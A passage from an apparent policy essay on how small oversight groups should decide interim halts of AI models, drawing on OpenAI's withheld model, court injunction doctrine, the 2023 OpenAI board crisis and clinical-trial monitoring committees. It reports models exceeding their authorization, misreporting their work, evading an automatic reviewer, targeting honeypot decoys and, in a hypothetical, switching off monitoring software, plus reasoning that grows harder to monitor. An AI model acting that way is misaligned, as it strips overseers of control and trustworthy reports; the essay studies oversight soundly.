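In the statement The Citizen quoted, Saachi Jain gave two reasons for holding back GPT-6.1 Astra: problems with how well it stayed within its authorization and with how it reported its work to users. If either failure was enough to stop the release, OpenAI had to fix both. A model that stayed within its permissions could still mislead users about what it had done, and accurate reporting would not make unauthorized access to systems acceptable.

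OpenAI already had tests that could have supplied a standard. One starts each task just after an automatic reviewer has refused something the model tried to do. The model passes if it stops or looks for a safer alternative, and fails if it tries a similar command again or exploits a weak setting to get around the reviewer. Another test uses decoy targets, or honeypots, to check whether a model attacks the systems around it when its task is very hard or impossible. GPT-5.6 Sol, without its production safeguards, targeted the decoys in 56 percent of these decoy tests.

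GPT-6 Astra never tried to get around the reviewer or went after the decoys, and on September 1 OpenAI called the model its most aligned to date. Four weeks later, the company decided the next version was not good enough to release. A clean result for one version is therefore weak evidence about the next. A group using this ground should require the new version to pass the tests itself, ideally along with some tests its developers have not used in training it.

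The standard determines what else the ground would forbid. Requiring that a model never exceed its permissions would probably stop most AI agents now in use, at least if they were tested hard enough. Comparing each model with its predecessor is more practical, but it would hold back a more capable model that makes slightly more mistakes, and it would permit any fault the predecessor already had. Jain gave no figure, so outsiders can't use her statement to tell which standard OpenAI applied to 6.1 or to check 6.2.

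A badly chosen standard could also reward giving up early, because that is the easiest way to get a persistent model to stay within its permissions. The test should therefore also measure how often the model finishes its work by permitted means.

#### Less monitorable models

The objection to less monitorable models is the broadest of the three. It goes back to *Chain of Thought Monitorability* (Korbak, Balesni, Barnes and colleagues, 2025), a position paper about reading a model's chain of thought, the reasoning it writes out before it answers. The paper made a mild recommendation that developers consider how their decisions affect monitorability, and weigh it alongside capability when deciding whether to train or release a model. Its roughly forty authors included OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, according to TNW's *Astra appears to think without showing its work* (2026).

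This became a practical dispute over Astra. Kahn (2026), in *Safety experts warn novel design of OpenAI’s Astra model ...*, explains that part of the model repeatedly processes its own output without writing it out as text. Studies have found that such designs can match ordinary ones with 50 to 90 percent less computing power, but people can't read the intermediate steps. Pachocki replied that OpenAI had limited the technique to keep Astra's reasoning legible.

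Several of the experts Kahn interviewed worried more about the precedent than about Astra. They feared that other companies would copy the technique and take it further, until nobody could read a model's reasoning. This is a purely broad ground, because it would count against Astra even if Astra were easy to monitor. It is also a weak basis for an interim halt, because the harm would come from what other companies do over months or years, and stopping one model for two weeks would do little to prevent that.

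In August, Balesni and others at OpenAI wrote a proposal for companies to agree not to pursue designs that hide a model's written reasoning, according to Hindustan Times' *The signal chats that cost OpenAI researchers their jobs*. An outside inspector with access to a design could probably check whether a company was complying. In the October letter, Korbak and colleagues make a much broader objection, to any development that makes frontier models harder to monitor.

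In November, OpenAI's *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?* (2026), a study Korbak worked on before his dismissal, made clearer how much this would forbid. The researchers used two indirect measures: how well a model reasons without writing its steps down, and how far it can control what it writes. Better pretraining and some design changes improved unwritten reasoning. RL and training on text from other models could increase a model's control over what it wrote. These are standard ways of making models more capable, so a strict reading of the letter would block most frontier progress. The researchers call both measures imperfect but expect models to become harder to monitor through their written reasoning as they become more intelligent.

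A ban on certain designs would be easier to follow and enforce, but it would not cover the effects of ordinary training. Pachocki said in September that monitoring could get harder for reasons unrelated to a model's design. The letter's ground covers every cause of harder monitoring, but it also forbids far more. An oversight group using it would need an exception for changes whose effects better monitoring can offset.

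The letter's objection applies only while companies rely on monitorability. OpenAI notes that people can also monitor a model through its actions or internal activity. If those methods became good enough, a decline in readable reasoning would matter less. A company eager to continue might claim too early that they are good enough, so the group should ask for evidence.

The *Preparedness Framework* contains a suitable test, in which specialists train a model to misbehave as cleverly as it can, then measure what share of its harmful actions the monitors catch. A group could require monitors to catch at least as large a share for the new model as for its predecessor. This would replace a general worry about monitorability with a finding about one model. TNW reported that Astra's reasoning was harder to monitor than its predecessor's when the model tried to evade oversight, so a group could have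 raised the narrow version of the objection in September.

Pachocki has since suggested, in The Straits Times' *OpenAI chief scientist urges industry limits on AI development*, that developers across the industry commit to common limits until their ability to monitor AI reaches "a certain concrete milestone." He did not specify the milestone or the first limit. When OpenAI adopted the idea on November 30, it cited the competitive disadvantage from its September pause as a reason for common standards, Anews reported. That is a fair argument for an industry agreement, since one company's restraint does not stop the others. But until someone defines the milestone, no oversight group can use it to decide when a model may restart.

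### What to put in writing

A written statement of reasons can be short, but it should let the board check the decision without having attended the meeting. Suppose two of the five members in the Friday example vote to take away the model's ability to run commands, and two votes are enough. Their statement might contain the following.

- From tonight until day sixteen, only twelve safety researchers may let the model run commands, and they must do so in an isolated environment. Other employees may use the model without tools.

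- In Friday's test, the model switched off its monitoring software in 3 of 50 runs. Both members have read the complete records of those three runs.

- The vote was two in favor and three against. Both supporters consider the test result a sufficient reason by itself. One of them also believes that the model is trying to avoid supervision in general, and the other does not.

- Nobody knows whether the model understood what the software was for, or whether it would behave the same way outside a test.

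- Removing the ability to run commands closes the only known route. Postponing the release would not have been enough, because employees already use the model.

- The ability can return when engineers have explained the behavior, repaired the cause and completed about 300 new runs without a repetition.

- The order also applies to any version that the company trains from this model, until that version passes the same test. The group takes no position on other models.

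Because the reasons are listed separately, the board can see what happens to the order if one of them fails. If the claim about avoiding supervision turns out to be wrong, both supporters still support the order. If the test itself was faulty, the order no longer has a basis and the company can lift it early. Without the last item, staff will treat a narrow order as a broad rule, or ignore it when the version number changes.

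The statement should come with some evidence chosen at random, because supporters of a halt will attach the most alarming runs and the model's developers will prefer the ordinary ones. According to TNW, the EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI requires signatories reporting on a new model to include five randomly selected samples of inputs and outputs from every relevant evaluation. An oversight group could similarly attach the three bad runs and five others that a computer picks at random.

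A dissent is most useful when it identifies the exact point of disagreement. The three members who voted against the order might accept the test result but consider the restriction too burdensome, or they might doubt the test. The board would handle these objections differently, because another week of testing could resolve doubts about the test but not a disagreement about the burden. The dissenters should also state what they would do instead and what evidence would change their minds.

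They might also make a prediction that someone can check before the board meets, for example that engineers will trace the behavior to a mistake in the test instructions. If the prediction comes true, the board has good reason to give their view more weight. Members who supported the order for a different reason should have the same opportunity to explain themselves, since the board may later find that their reason was better.

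None of this should delay the order. The group can put the restriction into effect on Friday night, issue its one-page statement by Saturday morning and give dissenters until Monday. After that, nobody should edit the original. US courts generally judge a government agency's order by the reasons the agency gave when it acted, a rule from *SEC v. Chenery* (1943). A safety board needs more freedom, since it would be reckless to restart a dangerous model merely because the group gave the wrong reason for stopping it. If engineers find a second fault on day five, the group should record it in a dated supplement, so the board can use the new evidence and still see what the members knew on Friday.

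## Allowing for what the wider body will decide

Before they vote, the five members may know that the board could disagree with Friday's one-page statement. Suppose several directors have complained that the company halts too many models, and the members expect the board to lift any halt when it meets in two weeks. They could treat that forecast as a reason not to halt, or they could act on their own view of the danger and leave the board to correct them.

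### Agent or independent judge

One position is that the group should do what the board would do, because it is the board's agent and has power only because the board can't meet in time. The best argument for this is legitimacy. A group that imposes a halt it knows the board would refuse is using the delay before the board meets to get a result it could not get by a vote. Predicting the board correctly also spares employees from losing a model and getting it back unchanged two weeks later.

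US federal judges do something like this when they apply the law of a state whose highest court has not settled a question. They predict how that court would rule, which lawyers call an "Erie guess," after a 1938 case. Clerkin (2021) collects cases in which a federal judge may set aside even a state high court decision that seems to settle the point, if the judge believes that court would now rule differently. The judge's own view of the best rule carries little weight, because the law is the state's. Reavley and Killian (2023), in *Against the Rule of Judges*, argue more broadly that judges should reach the result an informed observer would expect, whatever their personal notions of justice.

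The opposite position is that the group should judge the danger itself. If the five members vote as they think the directors would, and the directors then go along because the five have read the test records, nobody has judged the danger. The directors also have not yet seen the records of the three bad runs, so a forecast of their vote may reflect ignorance. The board can end a mistaken halt, but it may not be able to undo what a dangerous model does if the group leaves it running.

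Legal scholars have had a similar argument about whether lower courts should anticipate the Supreme Court's decisions. Huang's *The Foreshadow Docket* (2024) describes what happens when the Court issues an emergency order that hints at a change in the law. Nina Varsava compares judges to novelists who write successive chapters of one book, and argues that an author who can see where the plot is going should prepare for it. If the higher court will decide future cases its own way regardless, lower courts that anticipate its decisions treat like cases alike. Richard Fallon answers that lower courts must follow existing precedent, however wrong, until the Supreme Court itself overrules it. The Court has told them the same, including in *Agostini v. Felton* (1997). Lawrence Solum goes further and argues that judges who decide cases on such predictions seriously breach their duty.

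The board's written policy is the closest thing an oversight group has to precedent. If that policy requires a halt, the group should impose one even when it suspects the directors are about to relax the rule. The company's staff and the public are entitled to rely on the policy until the directors change it, which they can do at their next meeting.

Where the policy leaves a choice, a mixed approach is better than relying only on the group's own judgment or only on a prediction of what the board would decide. The group judges the facts itself and predicts the board's views only on values and tolerance for risk. This follows the National Research Council's division between estimating a risk and deciding how much of it to accept. The group should therefore try to work out what the board would want if it shared the group's view of the evidence.

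This approach is hard to apply to the many questions that combine facts and values, such as whether a safeguard is "adequate." Another difficulty is that the directors' values may differ from their likely votes. OpenAI's directors, for example, must put the mission first on safety questions, even if a halt costs the company revenue. A group under such a board should work out what that duty requires rather than predict how the directors might vote under commercial pressure.

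### What courts ask before they step in

Courts have three well-known tests for temporary orders. A preliminary injunction requires or forbids a party to do something until the trial is over. A stay suspends a ruling while a higher court considers it.

| Test | Temporary order | Forecast of the later decision | Harm and other interests |
|---|---|---|---|
| *Winter* (2008) | Preliminary injunction | The plaintiff is likely to win | Irreparable harm is likely; the balance of hardships and the public interest favor the order |
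| *Nken* (2009) | Stay during an appeal | The applicant makes a strong showing of likely success | Irreparable harm to the applicant; harm to other parties; the public interest |
| *Hollingsworth* (2010) | Stay until the Supreme Court considers the case | Four justices will probably take the case, and there is a fair prospect that a majority will reverse | Irreparable harm is likely; in close cases, the harms to both sides |

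The US Supreme Court case *Winter v. Natural Resources Defense Council* (2008) concerned the Navy's use of sonar in training off Southern California. Environmental groups said the sonar injured marine mammals. The Navy replied that it had trained there for 40 years without a documented injury. A lower court had asked only whether irreparable harm was possible. According to InforMEA, a United Nations portal on environmental law, the Supreme Court found this too lenient and required harm to be likely. The Court added that the Navy's need for realistic training would have outweighed the harm anyway.

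An oversight group should not adopt the "likely" standard from the *Winter* test. A 10 percent chance that a model is dangerous would probably fail that test, however terrible the danger. Judges have reason to be strict, since an injunction uses the force of the state against someone who may have done nothing wrong. A company needs less justification to switch off its own model for two weeks.

In *Nken v. Holder*, Chief Justice Roberts (2009) set out the test for stays in the case of a man who wanted to remain in the country while he appealed his deportation. The Court's opinion warned judges not to assume that the hardships always favor the person facing removal, partly because people who won their appeals could come back. Blackman (2013) recalls that the government had supplied information about how it handled deportations that later proved wrong. An oversight group faces the same risk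 when it asks management whether a harm can be undone, so it should ask for proof. For example, if engineers say they can revoke every credential the model has used, the group can ask them to demonstrate it before it decides.

The test in the Supreme Court's *Hollingsworth v. Perry* (2010) is the most explicitly predictive, because it requires justices to estimate how particular colleagues will probably vote. The justices used it to block the broadcast of a federal trial over California's ban on same-sex marriage. They found only that the lower-court judges had probably changed their rules improperly, and took no position on whether courts should broadcast trials. An oversight group can likewise reduce the chance of reversal by choosing a narrow ground.

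A single Supreme Court justice sometimes applies this test on behalf of all nine. In *Maryland v. King*, Chief Justice Roberts alone suspended a ruling against a state law on collecting DNA from people under arrest. He thought his colleagues would probably take the case because other courts had upheld similar laws. The Court reversed the ruling the following year, by five votes to four. Roberts relied on a disagreement among courts that anyone could check, and an oversight group can look for similar evidence in the board's past decisions and written policies.

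Prediction can also lead a judge to vote against his own preference. In 2014, Arizona's Maricopa County asked the Supreme Court to stay a ruling against an amendment to the state constitution. Justice Anthony Kennedy had entered a temporary order on his own, but the full Court then lifted it and refused the stay. Justice Thomas (2014), joined by Justice Antonin Scalia, agreed only because he saw no reasonable probability that four justices would take the case, a prospect he called "unfortunate." He explained both what he thought of the case and what he expected from his colleagues. A member of an oversight group who votes against a halt because the board would lift it should do the same, or the directors will read her vote as evidence that the model is safe.

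These forecasts were once very accurate. Blackman (2017), in *On the Roberts Court, A Grant of a Stay, Followed by A Cert Grant, Almost Always Yields a Reversal*, found that when the Court granted a temporary order and then heard the case, it reversed the lower court in 22 cases, with two exceptions. But the justices who predicted the result also decided it, so some may have stuck to their first view rather than predicted well.

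Huang describes several later cases that went the other way. In 2022 the Court suspended an order that required Alabama to redraw its congressional districts, and in 2023 it upheld the same order. In two immigration cases, the government lost at the emergency stage and later won. A group of five employees should not be very confident about how a board will vote if nine judges cannot reliably predict their own later votes.

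### A formula for temporary orders

In a 1978 article, the legal scholar John Leubsdorf tried to explain the purpose of these factors. A judge who acts before trial may get the case wrong, and some of the resulting losses will be irreparable by the time the trial ends. Leubsdorf thought the judge should choose the course that minimizes the probable irreparable loss of legal rights.

Judge Richard Posner (1986), in *American Hospital Supply Corporation v. Hospital Products Limited*, turned this idea into a formula. The judge should grant an injunction if

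P × Hp > (1 − P) × Hd

P is the probability that the plaintiff will win at trial. Hp is the irreparable harm to the plaintiff if the judge refuses the injunction, and Hd is the irreparable harm to the defendant if the judge grants it. A plaintiff with a 40 percent chance of winning should get the injunction if Hp is more than one and a half times Hd. A single official deciding whether to halt a model makes the same kind of comparison, except that P is the chance of danger.

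In that case, a manufacturer of surgical staplers had dropped its distributor, which was holding unsold stock worth between $10 million and almost $30 million. Normally the distributor could have collected damages after the trial, but the manufacturer was insolvent and might never have paid, so Posner treated the loss as irreparable. The distributor had also posted a $5 million bond to compensate the manufacturer if the injunction proved wrong, so some of the manufacturer's potential harm was reparable. The appeals court upheld the injunction.

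The restriction to irreparable harm is useful because it keeps an oversight group from counting every inconvenience of a halt at full value, which would overstate the harm the halt does. If a halt delays a report by a week and the staff can catch up afterward, most of that loss disappears. But nobody can make private data private again after an intruder has used the model to steal it.

Posner presented the formula as a summary of the existing tests and denied forcing judges into a "quantitative straitjacket." Many lawyers were not reassured. Mullenix (1987), in *Burying (With Kindness) the Felicific Calculus of Civil Procedure*, called his efforts "an abomination in theory and practice" and wanted courts to keep economic formulas out of procedure. Judge Hubert Will, who heard the Seventh Circuit's *Ball Memorial Hospital, Inc. v. Mutual Hospital Insurance*, preferred the traditional standards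 and reported the complaint that the formula and the stricter appellate review that came with it virtually abolished the trial judge's customary discretion.

Douglas Laycock made a deeper criticism, quoted in Bray's *Preliminary Injunctions on a Blank Slate* (2026). He thought the formula focused attention on the right question but argued that its quantities don't have single values even in theory, because each stands for a range of possible developments with different probabilities. He wanted judges to compare the factors in words, such as a strong or weak case and severe or slight harm. An oversight group could partly address this objection by testing whether its answer stays the same across a reasonable range of numbers.

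Leubsdorf and Posner both also rely on an early guess about who will win. Samuel Bray argues that this is the judge's least reliable estimate, because the evidence is incomplete and the central issue in a case can change as it proceeds. In *The Purpose of the Preliminary Injunction*, Bray (2025) worries that courts increasingly reduce a four-factor test to this one factor, the merits. He would use the merits mainly to screen out claims that raise no serious question, and then concentrate on what the court will be unable to do later if it does nothing now.

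Brooks (2023) reaches a similar conclusion from a different starting point. He argues that all court decisions involve uncertainty, but that a preliminary decision is special because the court will get to reconsider it. The judge should therefore give weight to option value, the benefit of keeping choices open. This argument usually favors a short halt, but stopping the model can also close off a choice, for example if a customer will sign with a competitor on Monday.

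### The Friday decision in numbers

Suppose the five members agree that there is a 10 percent chance the model is dangerous. If it is dangerous and runs until the board meets, the expected harm is 100 units. If it is safe, a halt does 3 units of harm. They also agree there is a 30 percent chance that the board will confirm a halt.

A group that compares expected harm would halt the model, because letting it run causes 0.1 × 100 = 10 units of harm on average, while halting it causes 0.9 × 3 = 2.7. If the group instead simply did what the board will probably do, it would let the model run, since the board is more likely to lift the halt than to keep it.

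The second calculation leaves out the 30 percent because the halt takes effect before the board votes. Even if the directors restart the model on day fourteen, the halt will have prevented any harm the model would have done in those two weeks. The forecast would matter more if the board could end the halt early, but it might still not change the answer. Suppose there is a 70 percent chance that the directors will end the halt after one day. If harm and cost both build up evenly over the two weeks, the expected harm prevented falls to 3.5 units and the expected cost to about 0.9, so halting is still better.

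A reversal may also harm the group. If it adds R units of harm, the expected harm from halting is 2.7 + 0.7R, which exceeds 10 only when R is above about 10.4.

| Basis for the decision | Cost of letting the model run | Cost of halting | Decision |
|---|---|---|---|
| The board's probable vote | — | — | Do not halt |
| Expected harm | 10 | 2.7 | Halt |
| Expected harm, reversal costs 5 | 10 | 6.2 | Halt |
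| Expected harm, reversal costs 12 | 10 | 11.1 | Do not halt |

What the group counts as harm from a reversal therefore matters a great deal. The members' embarrassment should count for almost nothing compared with the possible harm to other people. The disruption from switching the model off and on is real but small, and the 3 units may already include it. The strongest reason to worry about reversal is that the group could lose its authority, or its members could lose their positions, and be unable to stop the next dangerous model. That loss could exceed 10.4 units, but a timid group could exaggerate it more easily than the other harms.

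The calculation assumes that the board objects only to unnecessary halts. Directors may be just as unhappy if the group lets a model run that they would have stopped. If that criticism also costs R, letting the model run costs 10 + 0.3R, and the reversal cost has to exceed about 18 before the group should let the model run.

The board's likely opposition could also be evidence about the danger. For example, one director may have seen similar results at another company and learned that a faulty test caused them. With these figures, halting is worthwhile if the chance of danger is above 2.9 percent. To bring the estimate below that level, the director's information would have to be nearly four times as likely if the model were safe as if it were dangerous. A general impression that the board dislikes delays is not evidence about the danger.

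Under the mixed approach, the group keeps its own estimate of 10 percent but uses the board's values for the two harms. If the directors would put the danger at 20 units instead of 100, the expected harm of letting the model run is only 2 units, and the group should not halt. The same is true for any value below 27. The members can then discuss whether the board would really consider the danger less than nine times as bad as an unnecessary halt.

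### Does the prospect of reversal change decisions?

Research on judges gives some reason to think that review affects the people subject to it, though it is hard to separate fear of reversal from other influences. In a 1998 study, Frank Cross and Emerson Tiller examined how three-judge panels of the federal appeals court in Washington decided whether to defer to a government agency. When deferring meant accepting a result that the panel's majority probably disliked politically, panels whose judges all came from one party deferred 33 percent of the time, and panels with one judge from the other party deferred 62 percent of the time.

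Cross and Tiller suggested that the odd judge out acts as a potential whistleblower. She can write a dissent showing that the majority ignored the law, which may lead the full court or the Supreme Court to review the case. But she may also have persuaded her colleagues in discussion, and we can't tell from the two figures which happened. Either explanation supports letting a minority on an oversight group send its objections straight to the board.

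Other researchers have modeled review as a kind of audit. In a 2000 article, Charles Cameron, Jeffrey Segal and Donald Songer described a higher court that can see how a lower court ruled and some basic facts, but learns the details only by hearing the case, so it has to choose which cases are worth the effort. A conservative higher court can usually trust a conservative ruling from liberal judges, because they ruled against their own inclination, but it has more reason to check their liberal rulings. The researchers tested the model on search-and-seizure cases and found broad support for it.

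On this reasoning, a board can give more weight to a halt from a group that management appointed, because its members had reasons not to impose one. The same group's decision to let a model run deserves closer scrutiny. Boards are likely to scrutinize halts more, however, because a halt produces complaints and a formal order, while a decision to continue may leave the directors nothing to read. A group can then avoid being reversed by never halting a model. Sending the board a short record of each vote against a halt would remove that protection.

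The numbers from courts don't transfer easily to companies. The Supreme Court fully hears only about 60 cases a year, out of the tens of thousands that federal appeals courts decide, so most appeals judges have little reason to fear reversal in any one case. A company's oversight group, however, faces review every time if the rules send every halt to the board. Its members may also depend on the reviewers or the reviewers' colleagues for their jobs, whereas federal judges hold office for life.

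The standard that reviewers apply also matters. Posner explained that an appeals court should not overturn a preliminary injunction merely because it would have decided differently. It should be strongly convinced that the trial judge went beyond the permissible bounds of judgment, because that judge had to act in haste and saw the parties in person. A board could say in advance that it will review the Friday decision with similar deference, based on what the five members knew at the time. It should then decide afresh whether the halt continues. A director could vote to restart the model and still record that the group had been right to stop it, so a reversal would do the members much less harm.

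A group may follow another body for reasons other than fear of reversal. Some Texas appeals courts have had overlapping territory, and Judicature's *Predictability in the Law* explains that a panel there may have to choose between the rule it thinks better and the one a neighboring court has already adopted. If the courts disagree, people in the region don't know which law applies. Frost (2023), the chief justice of one of these courts, designed a study of that choice and predicted that judges would mostly favor the rule they thought correct, particularly where the law is developing quickly. Neither court reviews the other, so the example offers little evidence about fear of reversal. But the prediction suggests that agreement matters less when nobody yet knows the right answer, as is often the case with a new kind of AI failure.

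### How the first decision shapes the second

The group's decision also affects the wider body's vote, which the group was trying to predict. Suppose a board of eight splits evenly over whether a model should run. If the model is still running, a motion to halt it fails four to four, and if the group has already halted it, a motion to restart it fails by the same count. The directors' opinions are the same in both cases, so the outcome depends on what the group decided two weeks earlier.

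A halt also moves the burden of proof from those who are worried to the developers. That is reasonable after an alarm, but a group could abuse it by halting a model on slight evidence and leaving the developers to prove it safe. The board can guard against this by asking whether it would halt the model today if the model had been running all along. If it would not, and the only obstacle to restarting the model is the existing halt, the board should restart it.

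The decision also affects what evidence the board will have. Bray notes that a court learns more about what a new rule does if it lets the rule take effect, at least for some people. Similarly, two more weeks of use by several hundred employees would show how often the model interferes with its monitor, but the company would be running the experiment on its own staff and systems. Continuing the tests in isolation would provide much of the same information at less risk. Bray also suggests that courts set time limits more often and have the parties propose milestones that would justify ending or extending an order. For the Friday model, the milestones might be a result from the first 100 repeat runs by day five and an explanation of the fault by day ten.

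Some interim decisions leave the wider body nothing to decide. The order in *Hollingsworth* was temporary, but testimony ended later that month, and the live broadcast never took place. Allowing something to go ahead can also make a later decision harder. Blackman and Wasserman (2015) describe how, in the litigation over same-sex marriage, local officials issued marriage licenses as soon as a court ruled, before a final judgment, while state attorneys general rushed to obtain stays. Anyone seeking to reverse the ruling then had to deal with couples who had already married. If an AI company lets a model run for two more weeks, teams may build it into their work and customers may sign contracts, which would make the model harder for the board to stop than it was for the oversight group.

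People also tend to defend what they have already decided. Lynch (2014), in *The Lock-In Effect of Preliminary Injunctions*, warns that judges who give an early view of a case may cling to it at trial. This is likely to be strongest when a judge refused an injunction and irreparable harm followed, because changing course would mean admitting that the refusal was a mistake. Lynch bases this on research in psychology and economics and does not measure it in judges' decisions. He recommends that courts require only "serious questions" about the merits at the first stage, so that judges have less of an early opinion to defend. An oversight group could do the same by finding only that the model may be dangerous. If members of the group also sit on the board, as SSC members do at OpenAI, they should let others speak first when the board reviews their decision.

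Directors who took no part in the first decision may still anchor on the group's estimate, meaning that they start from its number and adjust too little. If the group's estimate is 10 percent, a director who would have said 2 percent on her own may settle on 7. Directors would be less influenced if they read the test records and wrote down their own estimates before opening the group's statement.

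The directors may also defer to the small group's decision. In the earlier example, five members are each right 70 percent of the time, and two votes are enough for a halt. A director who learns only that the group has halted the model should raise her estimate of danger from 10 percent to about 19 percent. She would learn much more from the vote count, because a halt with only two votes should lower her estimate below 10 percent.

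Courts differ on how far to defer to an interim order. McFadden (2021), in *The Precedential Effects of the Supreme Court's Emergency Stays*, discusses an immigration case in which Judge J. Harvie Wilkinson thought his court technically had the authority to disregard the Supreme Court's stay but that doing so would be imprudent. McFadden (2025) proposes that an emergency order's weight should depend on how it is explained. An order with a majority opinion would bind lower courts, an order without one would bind them only on the findings it necessarily required, and an unexplained refusal would generally carry no weight. Huang would give emergency orders less force, because each is only a guess the Court itself expects to replace.

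Those judges are deciding how much to defer to a higher court, whereas a board reviews a group below it and is free to ignore that group. The board could still borrow McFadden's idea that an order deserves more weight when the people who made it agreed on their reasons and wrote them down. If the group orders a halt without agreed, written reasons, the board should consider the order but not treat it as decisive.

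### Sounding out the board

The group could telephone some directors on Friday evening instead of guessing what the board will decide. A director may know something relevant, and one who hears about the problem early can start reading before the meeting. The group might also learn that the board can meet by video on Monday, which would make most of the forecasting unnecessary.

The calls carry some risks. Directors who hear a five-minute summary and give an opinion may feel bound by that opinion later. The chair may call only the directors she expects to agree with her, then tell the group that the board supports her. If one director is also the executive responsible for the release, management will learn of a possible halt, and can start lobbying against it, before the group has voted. Each call also makes a leak more likely.

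The group can reduce these risks by asking directors about their values rather than about the case. A director can answer "How many days of delay would you accept to avoid a one-in-ten chance of a serious breach?" without seeing the test records or committing herself to a vote. The chair should ask every director she can reach the same question and attach the answers to the group's record. Clinical trial committees often do something similar when they estimate how a trial will end before deciding whether to stop it, but they can calculate this from the data, and no such calculation exists for how a board will decide.

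It would be better still for the board to answer these questions before anyone raises an alarm. Once a year, the directors could consider several imaginary cases and write down in which ones they would want the system halted. The group would then have much less to predict. Silence or vague hints are a poor substitute for written guidance. Blackman and Wasserman count four apparent changes in the Supreme Court's stance on stays during the marriage cases, most of them unexplained, and lower courts struggled to work out what the justices wanted.

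### OpenAI's board in November 2023

The best-known reversal of a small group's decision at an AI company concerned a person rather than a model. On November 17, 2023, four of OpenAI's six board members removed Sam Altman as chief executive and Greg Brockman as board chair. Brockman quit the company the same day. The board said in its announcement that Altman had not been "consistently candid" with the directors, but it gave no examples.

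The directors had told almost nobody in advance. Microsoft, which had invested billions of dollars in OpenAI, found out shortly before the public did. By Monday, Microsoft had offered to hire Altman and Brockman, and more than 700 of OpenAI's roughly 770 employees had signed a letter threatening to follow them unless the board resigned. Ilya Sutskever, who had voted for the removal three days earlier, also signed. Late on Tuesday, OpenAI announced that Altman would return under a new board. Of the four directors who had removed him, only Adam D'Angelo kept a seat.

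No larger body had the formal power to overrule these directors, because they were a majority of the board. Employees and an investor forced them to reverse the decision by threatening actions that would have left the board with very little to govern. In a case like this, the group has to consider whether the people who must carry out its decision will do so, as well as how a committee will vote.

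OpenAI later hired the law firm WilmerHale to investigate. According to the company's summary, published in March 2024, the directors had acted within their broad discretion, but Altman's conduct did not require his removal. They had moved quickly, without a full inquiry, and had not warned key stakeholders or given Altman a chance to respond. They had not expected their decision to destabilize the company. The summary attributed the removal to a breakdown of trust, not to concerns about the safety of OpenAI's products, so the removal is a poor example of a failed safety halt.

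Helen Toner, one of the four, later said that they kept the plan secret because they expected Altman to do everything he could to undermine them if he heard about it. That is a fair reason for not sounding people out beforehand, but it doesn't explain why the announcement gave so little detail, since secrecy was no longer needed after the vote. Employees who might have accepted a detailed account had only one vague accusation to weigh against their loyalty to Altman.

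The episode shows that reversal can do a group far more harm than embarrassment. Three of the four directors lost their seats and any say in OpenAI's later safety decisions. In the Friday example, such a loss could well exceed 10.4 units. But a two-week halt is much less likely to provoke such a response. Employees' careers do not depend on one version of a model in the way many felt theirs depended on Altman, and the group can promise a date on which the board will reconsider the halt. It can also show staff the records of three runs in which the model switched off its monitor.

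## Evidence from clinical trials and blockchain projects

AI companies have published almost no cases in which a small group halted a model and a larger body then reviewed the decision. Medicine and blockchain projects have better records of similar decisions. Committees of outside experts have monitored some clinical trials since the early 1960s and can recommend stopping a trial early. Some blockchain projects let about a dozen people freeze software or money before the project's voters can act.

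### Who watches a clinical trial

In many clinical trials, some patients receive a new treatment and others a placebo, and neither the patients nor their doctors know who is getting which. This is called blinding. It keeps people's hopes from influencing the results, but it also makes it hard for the doctors to notice if the treatment is killing people. A data monitoring committee (DMC) is a small group of experts who can compare the patients on the treatment with those on the placebo while the trial is running. An advisory panel to the US National Institutes of Health (NIH) proposed formal committees of this kind in 1967 because it thought people running a trial could not be expected to judge its early results objectively.

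US rules require a data monitoring committee (DMC) only for certain emergency trials that enroll patients without their consent. But draft guidance from the FDA, the US drug regulator, strongly recommends one whenever patients are at risk of death or serious illness (*Use of Data Monitoring Committees in Clinical Trials*, 2024). The sponsor, usually a drug company or a public agency, appoints the members. Most are clinicians or experts in running trials, and one should be a statistician. A committee for an unusually risky trial may also include an ethicist.

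Members can be paid for this work but should have no other current financial tie to the sponsor or its direct competitors. The FDA also advises against appointing people known for strong views about the treatment. OpenAI's SAG would not meet the financial standard, because it consists of the company's own leaders.

Strict independence rules can exclude the researchers who know most about a treatment, because they have often worked with the people testing it. The FDA deals with this by splitting the meeting into open and closed sessions. Company representatives and investigators can answer questions in the open session. They then leave, and the committee discusses the comparative results with only the statistician who prepared them. An AI oversight group could easily do the same by questioning the engineers who trained a model and then deliberating without them.

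A DMC works under a charter that its members and the sponsor agree on before the first interim analysis, ideally before the first patient enrolls. The charter sets out when the committee meets, which data it sees, who votes, who may attend and what it can recommend. It also defines a quorum, which the FDA thinks should specify which disciplines must be present as well as how many members. A charter could then bar the committee from deciding without its statistician. The five-member group in the Friday example could use such a rule, because perhaps only one or two of its members can interpret the test records.

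The committee reports to the sponsor or to a steering committee that helps run the trial. It usually recommends continuing as planned, but it can recommend a change, such as a lower dose, or ending the trial. It can also recommend suspending enrollment or treatment temporarily until it has resolved some uncertainty, which is the closest equivalent to an interim halt.

The sponsor makes the final decision, so a DMC's formal power resembles the SAG's more than the SSC's. *Issues in data monitoring and interim analysis of trials*, a 2005 review, found general but not unanimous support for this arrangement, on the grounds that the organizers are ultimately responsible for the trial. But if a DMC warns of serious side effects, the sponsor has to investigate whether US rules require it to report the finding to the regulator. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* has no comparable outside check when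 Leadership rejects the SAG's advice.

### How repeated looks cause false alarms

A committee that checks a trial's results often enough may see a striking difference by chance. Researchers usually call a difference statistically significant if a treatment with no effect would produce one at least that large less than 5 percent of the time. That figure applies to a single look at the data. If a committee checks the data on a useless treatment at five evenly spaced points, and stops as soon as a difference passes the 5 percent test, the chance of a false positive rises to about 14 percent. With ten looks, it is about 19 percent.

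Statisticians correct for this with stopping boundaries, which specify how strong the evidence must be at each look. The O'Brien-Fleming boundary is extremely strict at first and relaxes as data accumulate. The Haybittle-Peto rule requires the same very strong evidence at every early look and leaves the final test almost unchanged. The table gives the limits for five looks as p-values. A p-value is the probability that chance alone would produce a difference at least as large as the one observed.

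| Look | No correction | O'Brien-Fleming | Haybittle-Peto |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.05 | 0.000005 | 0.001 |
| 2 | 0.05 | 0.0013 | 0.001 |
| 3 | 0.05 | 0.008 | 0.001 |
| 4 | 0.05 | 0.023 | 0.001 |
| 5 (final) | 0.05 | 0.041 | 0.05 |
| Overall chance of a false result | 14% | 5% | Just over 5% |

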